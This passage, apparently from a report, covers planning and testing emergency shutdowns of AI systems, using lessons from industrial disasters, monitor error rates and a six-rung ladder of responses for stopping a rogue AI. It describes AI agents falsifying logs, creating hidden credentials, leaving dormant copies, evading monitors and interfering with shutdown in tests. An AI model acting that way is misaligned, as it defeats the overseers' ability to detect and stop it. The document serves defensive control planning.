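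Unclear authority may be the easiest of these problems to fix. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of those sitting alone reported it. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only three groups out of eight. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only one in ten reported it. The students were strangers with no assigned duties, so trained staff should do better. But an engineer who sees a strange alert in a shared chat channel, where 30 colleagues seem unworried, is in a similar position.

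### Piper Alpha, 1988

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, operated by Occidental. Pipelines connected it to two other platforms nearby, Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, all three would have had to shut down if Piper Alpha's pumps for condensate (liquid separated from the gas) failed. On 6 July 1988, one of those pumps stopped. Operators apparently tried to start the other, unaware that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve. Condensate escaped and exploded at about 10 p.m., and 167 people died in the disaster.

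A major oil fire broke out within seconds, and smoke trapped many of the 226 people aboard in the living quarters (Sylvester-Evans, 1990). According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, the connected gas lines then burst one after another, Tartan's at about 10:20, a line from another field at about 10:50, and Claymore's at about 11:20. Tartan's line alone initially released about three tonnes of gas per second. Lloyd's Market Association (2025) attributes the severity of the accident largely to this oil and gas from the pipelines and to the loss of nearly all the emergency systems in the first explosion.

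The Claymore and Tartan oil platforms kept producing while Piper, a platform connected to them, burned. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, heard that Claymore's manager kept oil flowing for about an hour, although a superintendent on his own platform pressed him to stop. Meanwhile, the manager was trying to reach Piper and talking to the company's office on shore. Cullen concluded in 1990 that the managers of Claymore and Tartan were badly prepared for an emergency on a connected platform and should have shut down sooner.

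That judgement needs little hindsight. The managers knew that Piper was on fire and that pipes joined it to their own platforms, and they could restart production after a stop. The stopping rule clearly justified stopping even if they thought there was only a small chance that their oil was feeding the fire.

The number of lives an earlier stop would have saved is much less certain. The Tartan line failed only 20 minutes after the explosion, so only a very quick decision could have affected that failure. Less oil might have meant a smaller fire under the line, but a high-pressure gas line stays full when pumping stops, and smoke had already trapped many of the people who died. Other defences had failed too. Piper's crew kept the diesel fire pumps on manual control during diving operations, so nobody could rely on them to start automatically. Even with the pumps running, scale would have blocked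 many of the sprinkler heads, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's (1990) report on Cullen's findings.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating drilling rig owned by Transocean. On 20 April 2010, its crew was closing off an exploratory well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico when the well blew out. Eleven people died, the rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The rig had an emergency disconnect button that signals the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and shears on the seabed, to cut the drill pipe, seal the well and release the rig.

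The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) reconstructs what happened on the bridge after the explosions. The supervisor of the seabed equipment came in and announced that he was disconnecting. The captain answered, "No, calm down. We're not EDSing," referring to the emergency disconnect system. BP's representative, standing by the panel, said that the crew had shut the well, but when the supervisor insisted on leaving, the representative told him to press the button, and he did. About five minutes later the rig's installation manager arrived, and the captain asked him for permission to disconnect, which the supervisor had already tried to do.

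The master had reason to be confused, because the installation manager commanded the rig while it was attached to a well, and the master commanded it under way or in an emergency. When the explosions began, nobody handed over command. The Coast Guard found that the master did not know he had the authority to disconnect. BOEMRE's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), the parallel inquiry by the federal offshore regulator, found that Transocean's manual gave him no defined part in an emergency disconnect. The drilling crew were supposed to start the disconnect, and investigators found no evidence that they tried.

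The physical evidence does not support the conclusion that confusion over command caused the disaster. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) puts the first attempt to disconnect seven minutes after the fire started and concludes that the explosion or fire had apparently destroyed the control cables. Even working shears would probably not have prevented the explosions and deaths, because gas had already risen past them towards the rig. They might still have kept the rig afloat and made the spill much smaller.

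The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) later concluded that the explosion probably triggered an automatic system meant to cut the pipe and seal the well, and that this system also failed. ENR's *CSB on Deepwater Horizon pipe buckling caused blowout preventer failure* reports that, in the Board's account, the pipe had buckled within minutes and the shears punctured it instead of sealing it. BOEMRE listed the late disconnect only as a "possible contributing cause" of the failed response.

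BOEMRE rated another missed stop more seriously. At about 9:48 p.m., some 20 gas alarms began to show the highest level on the bridge, and the officer on duty did not tell the engine room to shut down the engines, which could ignite gas. Her training had never covered so many alarms at once. The first explosion came 30 seconds to a minute after the first alarm. The Coast Guard thought an immediate engine stop might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* objects that stopping the engines would also have cut off emergency systems such as the fire pump. That risk was real when the officer had to decide, even though the explosions soon cut the power. Nobody can weigh two such risks in under a minute, so someone has to weigh them beforehand.

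The best chance to stop came about two hours earlier, when the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas. The drill pipe showed pressure when it should have shown none. The crew discussed this, ran a second test on a different pipe, and accepted an incorrect explanation they called the "bladder effect". A BP engineer on shore told the company's representative on the rig that a properly arranged test could not produce such a reading, but let the work go on. BOEMRE called the misreading of the tests a cause of losing control of the well. This criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, because the crew had noticed the abnormal reading at the time.

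Criticism of the following hour does depend partly on hindsight. An expert working for the investigators found clear signs in the recorded data from about 9 p.m. that the well was flowing, but he was reading one set of curves at a desk. The crew was moving fluid between several tanks, which hid some of the signals, and at 9:10 it routed the flow around one of the meters. That was poor practice, but it also meant that people on the rig could not see the signs as clearly as the expert did.

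### Moving the decision to before the crisis

All these difficulties are smaller before an emergency, when people have time to argue about costs, consult lawyers and ask someone sceptical. If they agree in advance on what will make them shut the system down, during the emergency they only have to recognise that the agreed condition has occurred.

A preset trigger is such a condition written down in advance, and it works only for the dangers its writers thought of. Transocean's manual had one for the rig's position. Green meant normal operation, yellow meant the crew should prepare to disconnect because the rig was losing its ability to stay in place, and red meant they had to disconnect. On 20 April the danger came from the well and not from drifting, so the colours did not help.

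A shutdown trigger also has to name something that people can observe. Staff can check a log to see whether "the agent reads a password that its task does not require", but they would have to argue during the emergency about whether "the agent behaves dangerously" applies. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been writing observable triggers for three behaviours that occurred in it: attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attempts to defeat another company's security. Each trigger will have a severity level and a set response.

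Another remedy is to let any one person stop the work. On the Deepwater Horizon, BP, Transocean and the contractor Halliburton all had such policies. Every witness before BOEMRE's panel knew about them, but nobody used them that day. Joseph Keith, a contractor who monitored the fluid coming out of the well, was unhappy that he couldn't measure it properly because so much of it was moving around. He testified that somebody should have stopped the work. When asked why he hadn't, he said he "just didn't think of it at the time."

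The accident shows that permission to stop work isn't enough. BOEMRE found no evidence that the crew knew of the whole series of anomalies, and people can't stop work over a danger they haven't recognized. Even someone who recognizes the danger has to interrupt colleagues, delay an expensive job and perhaps be wrong in front of everyone. But one day on one rig can't show that stop-work authority is useless, because the inquiry would never have heard about the days when it prevented an accident.

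A default to stop removes much of that burden, because people then have to justify continuing rather than stopping. OpenAI introduced such a default, the 30-minute rule, in August 2026. When monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams must pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" that the alarm is false. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers all tool use.

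The rule replaces the formula's estimate of p with a deadline, so nobody has to argue that the danger is above 1%, and investigators can't keep taking another half hour. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes between the monitoring system's first detection of a problem and the alert, so an activity could continue for an hour before the pause. That may be acceptable for a research run in a sealed environment, but an agent that pays one invoice a second would pay 3,600 invoices in that time.

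The new rule is harder to apply to the alert of 27 June than to the one of 19 July. Responders had worked out that the agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff still saw no need to stop the run. If a "false" alarm is one where the suspicious activity didn't happen, the rule would have required a pause. If the term also covers activity that was harmless or expected, the same staff could have sincerely dismissed the alert well within 30 minutes. The rule needs to define "false", and should probably require a second person to agree to each dismissal.

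OpenAI is also building a system that will terminate an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond within a short, unspecified period. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes the company's broader goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." Automatic termination helps when an executive is on a plane or no one reads a weekend alert. It would not have triggered on 27 June, when people answered promptly and decided to continue. OpenAI has not yet decided who may order a pause or who may approve a restart.

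### False stops and ignored alarms

Whether rules like these are worth the expense depends mainly on the monitor's error rate. If false alarms are frequent, needless stops could become very expensive and staff could learn to ignore the alarms. Suppose that one in 10,000 runs of an AI system is a real emergency, and that a monitor catches 90% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless runs. Over 10,000 runs, it would raise about 50 false alarms. With the earlier costs, stopping at every alarm wastes $1 billion but prevents an expected loss of $1.8 billion, so it is worth doing even though 98% of the stops are needless.

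Half an hour of checking would cut the waste by $900 million, to $100 million, if it let responders show that 45 of the 50 alarms are false. But they may also wrongly dismiss some real alarms. Dismissing one in ten would add $180 million in expected losses, on top of any harm a real emergency does while they check.

But if the monitor raises false alarms on 5% of harmless runs, the objection holds. About 500 needless stops would then cost $10 billion, far more than the emergency they were meant to prevent. A better monitor or a cheaper stop would reduce that cost. If pausing a research evaluation costs $100,000, those 500 false stops cost only $50 million. A default to stop is therefore easiest to defend for internal research, which is where OpenAI has mostly applied it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring itself adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it watches.

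OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system for its API that can automatically block a single conversation, and warns that the system "can miss issues or flag legitimate activity". A false alarm there interrupts one task. It would be reckless to let the same kind of alarm automatically stop an entire model that hospitals or emergency services depend on. An attacker could also trigger false alarms to take the service down. In such cases, the default might be to cut off the agents' riskiest tools and leave the rest running while people decide whether to stop the model.

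There is good evidence that people come to ignore unreliable alarms, but the findings are mixed. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) gave students a task during which alarms of varying reliability sounded. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, answering roughly half if half were true. People who did the same with a monitor whose alarms are 98% false would ignore nearly all of them, although the students had little to lose. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Christopher Wickens, Stephen Rice and colleagues (2009) examined about 500 collision warnings from five American air traffic control centres. Nearly half were false, but they found no sign that controllers at the centres with more false warnings had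 stopped responding. Controllers may tolerate so many false warnings because they can check each one by glancing at their screens.

If a system stops by default, it halts when nobody responds to an alarm. People can no longer keep it running by ignoring alarms, so they have a stronger motive to get around them in other ways. They can dismiss every alert by reflex, raise the level at which it sounds, or disconnect it. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon did the last of these. They had set certain gas detectors to show readings on a panel without sounding an alarm, because false alarms woke people who were asleep. They had also bypassed an automatic system that cut electrical power when the ventilation safety features failed. The chief electrician had heard that the system had been bypassed for five years and that the entire fleet did the same. Piper Alpha's fire pumps, which were on manual control,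 are a similar case.

The danger raised in this objection is real, but it is a reason to maintain the rule better. Managers need to count how many alarms turn out to be false, sample the dismissals to see whether they were right, and put an expiry date on every bypass. If false stops are too expensive, managers should change the trigger openly, or the night shift will change it informally by dismissing or bypassing alarms.

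A default of pausing after an alert does not help when monitoring misses the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, giving the monitor ten tries at each. According to Axios, the monitor caught eight of the attacks on every try and missed 20 on every try. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on models' written reasoning, which, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out, does not always reflect the models' real goals. OpenAI says it has designed its training to keep models from learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning. A person who notices something wrong must therefore be able to order a stop without an alert, and the system should then also stay paused until somebody shows it is safe to continue.

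## Testing whether the off switch works

An emergency off switch is idle nearly all the time, so it can break without anyone noticing until they need it. Emergency equipment at nuclear and chemical plants has the same problem, so engineers there run proof tests, which are periodic tests meant to reveal hidden faults. Simple arithmetic shows how much these tests help and why testing more often eventually stops helping.

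### How often to test an idle device

Suppose hidden faults appear in a switch at an average rate of λ a year, and staff test it every T years and repair any fault they find. As long as λT is small, it is roughly the chance that a fault appears between two tests. The fault may appear at any moment in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. The average chance that the switch is broken when an emergency begins is therefore:

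λT × ½ = λT/2

If a switch develops one hidden fault every ten years on average, it has a 5% chance of failing in an emergency when tested yearly and about a 0.4% chance when tested monthly.

This assumes that a test reveals every fault, which few tests do. Suppose it reveals 70% of them, and the other 30% stay hidden until a complete overhaul every two years. The missed faults appear at a rate of 0.03 a year. The same formula, with two years as the interval, gives 0.03 × 2/2, or 3%, and more frequent tests cannot reduce that part:

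| Time between tests | Chance of failure if tests reveal every fault | Chance of failure if tests reveal 70% |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 6.5% |
| One month | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| One week | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| One day | 0.01% | 3.0% |

A company that switched from monthly to daily tests would do thirty times as much work to lower the chance of failure by 0.3 percentage points. If it kept testing monthly but improved the test until it revealed 95% of faults, the chance of failure would fall to 0.9%.

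The faults that a shutdown test misses are often in parts of the path that it skips. Stopping an AI service takes a working alarm, a login that still opens the control panel, a command that reaches every data centre, a cloud company that acts on the request, and a way to confirm that the service has stopped. If each of these five parts has a 2% chance of being broken, the chance that at least one is broken is almost 10%. A perfect test of the command alone lowers that only to about 8%. A good test has to cover the whole path, from the alarm to the confirmation that the service has stopped.

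### Salem, 1983

At each of the two reactors at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, current flowing through two circuit breakers held up the control rods. If either breaker opened, the rods dropped into the core and stopped the reaction. An automatic shutdown signal opened the breakers by releasing a latch in each. The operators' manual switch released the same latch and also energised a separate coil, which could open the breaker even if the latch had stuck.

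On 22 February 1983, the water level in a steam generator at Unit 1 fell too low. The protection system correctly signalled for a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. An operator stopped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. Investigators at the plant focused on the manual shutdown and missed the failure of the automatic one. Three days later, while the reactor was starting up again, both breakers failed in the same way, and 25 seconds passed before the manual shutdown.

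The plant's owner discovered the earlier failure only on 26 February, when the NRC's questions led it to go through a computer printout more carefully. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) reports that in the worst case NRC staff analysed, operators had about a minute and a half to trip the turbine before pressure in the reactor's cooling system exceeded its design limit, so 25 seconds was quick enough. But the operator's speed on 22 February had hidden the fault. The same can happen in an AI drill if an engineer steps in before the automatic stop has time to act.

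Salem's owner had been testing each breaker's latch every two months. In August 1982 a test caught a faulty breaker on Unit 2, and in January 1983 a breaker there failed during a real shutdown. Technicians then cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the latches on Unit 1. Both of its breakers opened properly on 20 February, two days before they failed. NRC staff judged the testing ineffective. They blamed the failures mainly on excessive wear, which poor lubrication and maintenance had accelerated. Nobody had run a preventive maintenance programme for the breakers since their installation.

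The plant had two breakers so that if one stuck, the other could still shut down the reactor. Houston (1983), in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, calculated how often staff would have to test them to keep the chance of both being stuck at 3 in 100,000. If the breakers fail independently at a rate λ, each is broken with probability λt at a time t after the last test, and both are broken with probability (λt)². The average over the interval T between tests is (λT)²/3. Reactors of this design had recorded 21 breaker failures in 220 reactor-years, or about 0.095 a year, so staff would have to test the breakers every 35 days.

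At Salem's two-month interval, the same formula gives a chance of about 1 in 11,500 of finding both breakers stuck. In fact, both failed together twice in four days because they had been neglected in the same way. Houston had noted that his formula left out such common causes. He also treated the pair as a single device that had failed once in 250 reactor-years, and λT/2 then gave a test interval of six days. With the manufacturer's own failure data, the formula for independent breakers gave an interval of 2.5 years. An answer that can range from six days to 2.5 years reflects the failure data more than the breakers, and a developer with no record of failed shutdown tests has even less data to put into the formula.

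AI companies also have reason to doubt that their off switches are independent. Two switches that need the same login system or the same on-call engineer may fail together. Staff can check this by making the shared system or person unavailable and trying both switches.

Before Salem restarted, the NRC required separate tests of the automatic latch, the coil and the manual switch. It later required such independent testing at all plants, according to the NRC's *Issue 75*, and had plants of Salem's type wire the automatic signal to the coil as well. A single test with the manual switch could have passed with the latch still stuck, because the coil could open the breaker. Similarly, stopping an AI model by typing a command does not test whether the automatic trigger works.

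More testing can also do harm. The owner proposed testing the coils every week, but Houston objected because the reactor depended on a single train of the protection system's logic during each test, and staff might fail to put everything back properly afterwards. Dircks listed frequent operation among the likely contributors to the wear. Software doesn't wear out, but a test can leave an alarm muted or a switch disconnected, so every shutdown test should end with someone checking that the switch is ready for use again.

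### Knight Capital, 2012

Operators at the Salem nuclear plant could stop the reactor without knowing why the breakers had failed. Staff at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, tried to repair a faulty system while it kept trading.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for its order router, the software that sent customers' orders to trading venues, on seven servers but not on an eighth. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that triggered a function called Power Peg in the old code. Knight no longer meant to use Power Peg but had never removed it. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* recounts that the function could no longer count the shares already bought or sold. When the eighth server received a customer's order with the flag, it kept sending out new orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

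In the 45 minutes after the market opened on 1 August, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had also unintentionally sold about $3.15 billion of shares. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for every minute the router ran.

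While trying to fix the problem, technicians made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began running Power Peg too. SiliconANGLE (2013) reports that Knight had no procedures for such an incident. Its systems had also sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, but nobody treated such messages as important, and they went unread.

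The technicians removed the new code, but this rollback failed because the earlier version contained the fault. They could have avoided that risk by cutting the router's connection to the market, which would have ended the trading whatever the cause. This criticism relies little on hindsight, since a firm making more than a thousand unwanted trades a second can decide to stop without knowing why they are happening. Stopping would have left customers' orders unfilled, but there were only 212 of them.

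When a model misbehaves after an update, an AI developer's engineers will be tempted to look for the fault before stopping the service, and they may be right that a small change would fix it. A drill can make them stop the service first, using a method that works without a diagnosis. The organisers can also leave one server on an old version before the drill to see whether anyone checks what each server is running.

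### Breaking live systems on purpose

Large computer services have to keep running, so some companies test them by deliberately breaking parts while customers are using them. Google calls its programme DiRT, for Disaster Recovery Testing. Kripa Krishnan, who ran it, described it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) as a yearly exercise that lasts several days and involves the whole company. Engineers break live systems, and the organisers keep some leaders and experts out of the response to see whether their colleagues can manage without them.

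The most useful example for shutdowns is a Google test that went wrong. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes how engineers blocked access to one test database out of a hundred to find hidden dependencies on it. Within minutes, users inside and outside the company lost access to important systems. The engineers called off the test and tried to reverse the block, but couldn't. They restored access with a method they had tested before, which took up to an hour. The reversal procedure was flawed, and they had never tried it in a test environment. Google has since required thorough testing of such procedures before large experiments.

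The test found the hidden dependencies while the engineers were watching and knew what they had just changed. But it also harmed real users, and a company whose customers include hospitals might reasonably refuse to run it.

Netflix limits the harm from testing by starting small. Its program Chaos Monkey switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are available to fix any problems. A later tool, which Netflix engineers described in *FIT: Failure Injection Testing* (2014), makes chosen requests between services fail. The engineers start with a single test account or device, then move to a growing share of real traffic. In *Chaos Engineering* (2016), Ali Basiri and colleagues at Netflix explain that before an experiment, they predict that a measure of normal service, such as the number of customers who start a video each second, will hold steady. If it falls, they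 have found a weakness.

AI developers can copy this gradual approach, but a shutdown test passes only if every copy of the model stops, whereas Netflix's test passes if the service keeps running without the missing server. Engineers design large services to keep running, so the software that manages them typically starts a new copy whenever one fails. An engineer who shuts down copies one by one may see them replaced within a minute. To stop the model, engineers have to change the setting for how many copies should run, in every region. A company that is good at surviving Chaos Monkey may therefore be bad at shutting down a model, and testers can't learn this from its reliability record.

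A developer could begin by shutting down a test model that no customer uses, then one small group of servers, and then one region while others take over its customers. None of these tests shows whether staff can stop everything at once. The developer can conveniently test that when it retires an old model, because the model's customers have already moved elsewhere or know that they must. Staff can carry out the retirement as if it were an emergency, timing the shutdown and involving the cloud companies. Retirements are too rare to replace monthly tests, but they can reveal faults that smaller tests miss.

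### Who holds each switch

Testing the whole path is difficult because no single organisation owns it. Feldgoise and colleagues divide the places where someone could stop an AI system into intervention levels, which range from chips and buildings to software and communications. Each level has one or more intervention owners, the organisations with technical control of the switch there, which may not have helped build the model. A level can also have both narrow and blunt switches. For example, an owner may be able to disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, or to block one internet address or many.

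A data centre operator can safely practise disconnecting a single chip with little disruption. But switching off the whole building may need different equipment and different people's permission, so a drill on one chip tests only part of that process.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report from Brown University, arrange the possible responses as a ladder with six rungs. People climb to a higher rung when the ones below it have failed, and cutting off electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly. The first three columns below follow their ladder, and the last gives a test that could suit each rung:

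| Response | Who can do it | Why it might fail | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detecting and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough | Imitate the forbidden behaviour harmlessly and see who notices |
| 2. Disconnecting voluntarily from the network and revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about | Revoke a test agent's access, then try everything it could use before |
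| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines that the developer doesn't control | Stop one model version everywhere, including on partners' clouds |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Call the operator at night and have staff switch off one rack |
| 5. Forcing a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, operators of shared data centres | One missed connection is enough to keep the system online, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested | List every connection of one site, then cut them all while the site is out of use |
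| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad | Hold a tabletop exercise with the utility, lawyers and the data centre |

Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop it immediately, even when staff know about every credential. Some access tokens stay valid until they expire because the service that receives them doesn't check with the issuer whether they have been revoked. If such a token lasts an hour, the agent may be able to keep sending emails or payments for almost an hour after staff revoke the token. The control panel would already list it as revoked, so staff would discover the delay only by trying to use the token.

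Colgan and colleagues invent a case in which several rungs fail. A medium-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work, and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials under the firm's billing account. It also gives the firm falsified logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer can't help, because the licence gives it no control over the agent or the machines that run it.

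The case is invented, but an ordinary commercial contract could create the same gap in control. A developer that ran drills only on its own servers would not find this gap. The developer and its licensees have to run through the first three rungs together to establish who could stop an adapted copy. If only the licensee could, the developer can ask for its own switch before renewing the licence.

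Colgan and colleagues also argue that several failures might happen at once because a capable system that opposed its operators would try to cause them. It could deceive the people who would order a stop, or break into the computers that would carry it out. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) cites research in which some models interfered with shutdown attempts during tests, so the switch must not depend on the model's cooperation. This means the model should have no access to the machines that run the switch, and staff need to test the switch while the model is busy, without first asking it to finish.

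### Cutting off the electricity

Cutting grid power may not shut down a data centre, because data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running without it. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power. The grid operators' own reports show how quickly the backup takes over.

On 22 July 2026, a power line in Northern Virginia failed, and protective equipment took it out of service. Data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts left the grid and switched to backup power, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. Similar events in July 2024 and February 2025 each involved about 1,500 megawatts. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains in its *Incident Review* that the data centres' equipment switched over in 2024 after repeated voltage drops, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Batteries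 can take over at once and keep the computers running until a generator starts. About 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours, partly because some data centres have to be reconnected by hand.

In these events the data centres disconnected themselves from the grid, and nobody was trying to turn them off. The events are still good evidence that cutting grid power wouldn't stop the computers promptly. They are weaker evidence about how long a data centre could keep running, because the operators could normally reconnect, whereas a data centre that was deliberately cut off would eventually run out of fuel. A switch between the batteries and the computers would stop the computers much faster, but it belongs to the data centre operator, and if the operator is willing to use it, nobody needs to cut the grid connection.

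Suddenly cutting power to a data centre can also disturb other people's supply. In July 2026, the loss of the first data centres raised the voltage, and a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts then disconnected. PJM brought the grid back under control within nine minutes. A utility that planned to cut off a large data centre would have to prepare for the same effect.

US law is another obstacle. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to a system that had escaped its operator's control. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the people who wrote the grid's rules never anticipated an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or that a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the system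 could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

Colgan and colleagues accept that legal obstacles might not last long in an obvious catastrophe, when officials would probably act first and deal with the courts later. Their argument concerns a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable machines. They also say that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than people can find it and issue an order. A power cut would therefore be both necessary and effective in a fairly narrow set of circumstances, so a developer with limited time for drills should spend most of it on the first four rungs.

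### Confirming that every copy has stopped

After pressing the switch, an engineer still has to check whether it worked. OpenAI missed a copy of a system in July 2026. To avoid this mistake, staff need to list every copy before an emergency.

The list should cover every place where the weights are stored and every machine permitted to load them, as well as the copies that serve customers. Tests, safety evaluations and internal experiments may each have their own copies, and adapted versions may run under different names. For agents, staff also need a list of scheduled tasks and outstanding credentials. A drill can check the first list against billing records or the access log of the weights, since the chips used by an unregistered experiment are still billed.

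Once staff have sent the stop command, they need evidence that doesn't come from the system they are stopping. An agent that can falsify its own logs may find it much harder to falsify a meter belonging to another company. A control panel may show only that it sent the command. Network equipment can show whether replies are still leaving the building, and power meters can show whether chips are still working hard. Neither is conclusive alone, because a busy data centre also runs other customers' jobs, and an idle copy of the system sends nothing and uses little power.

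The organisers of a drill can test how well searchers find running copies of an AI system by planting some. They might start 20 harmless copies, including some on an old test cluster and in a partner's cloud, without telling the searchers where. If the searchers find only 17, they would probably miss some real copies too. The result depends on where the organisers hide the copies, so at least a few should be in places where nobody would normally look.

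Two teams that search separately can also estimate how many copies both have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 copies and the other finds 30, with 24 found by both. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If its 30 copies are also 60% of all copies, there are 50 in total. Together the teams have found 46, so about four are still missing. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes that a copy's chance of being found in one search is unrelated to its chance in the other. Both teams are likely to miss a copy with hardly any traffic, so the true number missing is probably higher than four.

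Some copies may not be running during the search. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a system, which stops it from acting, from eliminating it, which must happen before anyone relaxes the containment. An AI system that works against its operators might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart from them once people reconnect the network. Even without such a system, a scheduled job may reload the model at midnight, or a server that was down for repairs may start with its old instructions.

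Staff can catch these cases by watching for longer and by removing the permission to load the weights. In a drill, the organisers can plant a harmless job that starts a copy of the model six hours after the apparent stop. If the permission is gone, the job will fail and leave an error in the log. If the copy starts, the team can measure how long it runs before anyone notices. The recorded time to confirmed stop should include this period, even if staff believed the shutdown was already complete.

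## Keeping dependent services running, and switching back on

How well people manage without the AI system after a shutdown largely determines the cost of a needless stop, and therefore how sure anyone must be that the danger is real before ordering one. Suppose a four-hour investigation would allow $15 million of harm if the danger were real. A fallback that cut the cost of a needless stop from $20 million to $5 million would then lower the probability of danger needed to justify stopping at once from 57% to 25%.

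### How a shutdown does harm

On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, found a ransom note on one of its computers. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that staff began shutting down the pipeline at about 5:55 a.m. and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles had stopped. They feared the attackers could move from the office network into the pipeline's controls. The company did not begin restarting the pipeline until 12 May, and by then thousands of filling stations had run out of fuel.

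Fear of harming customers doesn't always delay a shutdown for long. Colonial Pipeline's staff had standing permission to stop the pipeline and did so about an hour after finding the ransom note. But that fear was one reason OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in 2025 took a full day.

The harm from stopping an AI system depends on what it was doing. A hospital that uses a model to sort scans by urgency would go back to reading them in order of arrival, and a scan showing a stroke might wait behind routine ones. A utility might lose the system that directs repair crews after a storm. Software companies use models in the automated pipelines that test and release each change, so a stop can also delay security fixes.

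A stop can also interrupt agents halfway through a task. In the Friday evening example, the 2,000 companies' agents each make one payment a minute. If an agent needs one second after each payment to record it, a stop at a random moment would catch about 33 of them (2,000 / 60) between sending a payment and recording it. When the service returns, those agents would find the invoices still marked unpaid and pay them again.

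### What customers lost in June 2026

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a limited test of how customers cope, even though it came without warning and lasted 19 days. There is little published evidence that anything important broke. Fable had been on sale for only three days, and Forrester's *Total Recall*, an analysis by a technology advisory firm, judged substantial harm to large companies unlikely because most had not yet built the models into their products.

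Customers also had an obvious replacement in Anthropic's other models. GitHub apologised for the disruption and pointed Copilot users to those models, including Opus 4.8, the strongest still available. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves a notice in which Amazon told cloud customers they could keep using the other models "in full confidence".

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides the best measurements. It followed 297 software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub before, during and after the suspension, all of whom had used Fable in its first three days. They stopped using Fable within a day of the order, and during the suspension 74.6% of their pull requests (proposed code changes) named Opus 4.8. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable.

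Losing Fable made no clear difference. The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). The developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable's release and 5.0 during the suspension.

These results are weak evidence about the disruption itself. Hua left out the weekend after the withdrawal, when people were switching, because code proposed then might have been written with the old model. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the submitters had merged 95% themselves, so a merge mostly shows that the submitter was satisfied. A programmer can also choose another model in seconds, whereas a company that has built one into a product may have to change and retest its software.

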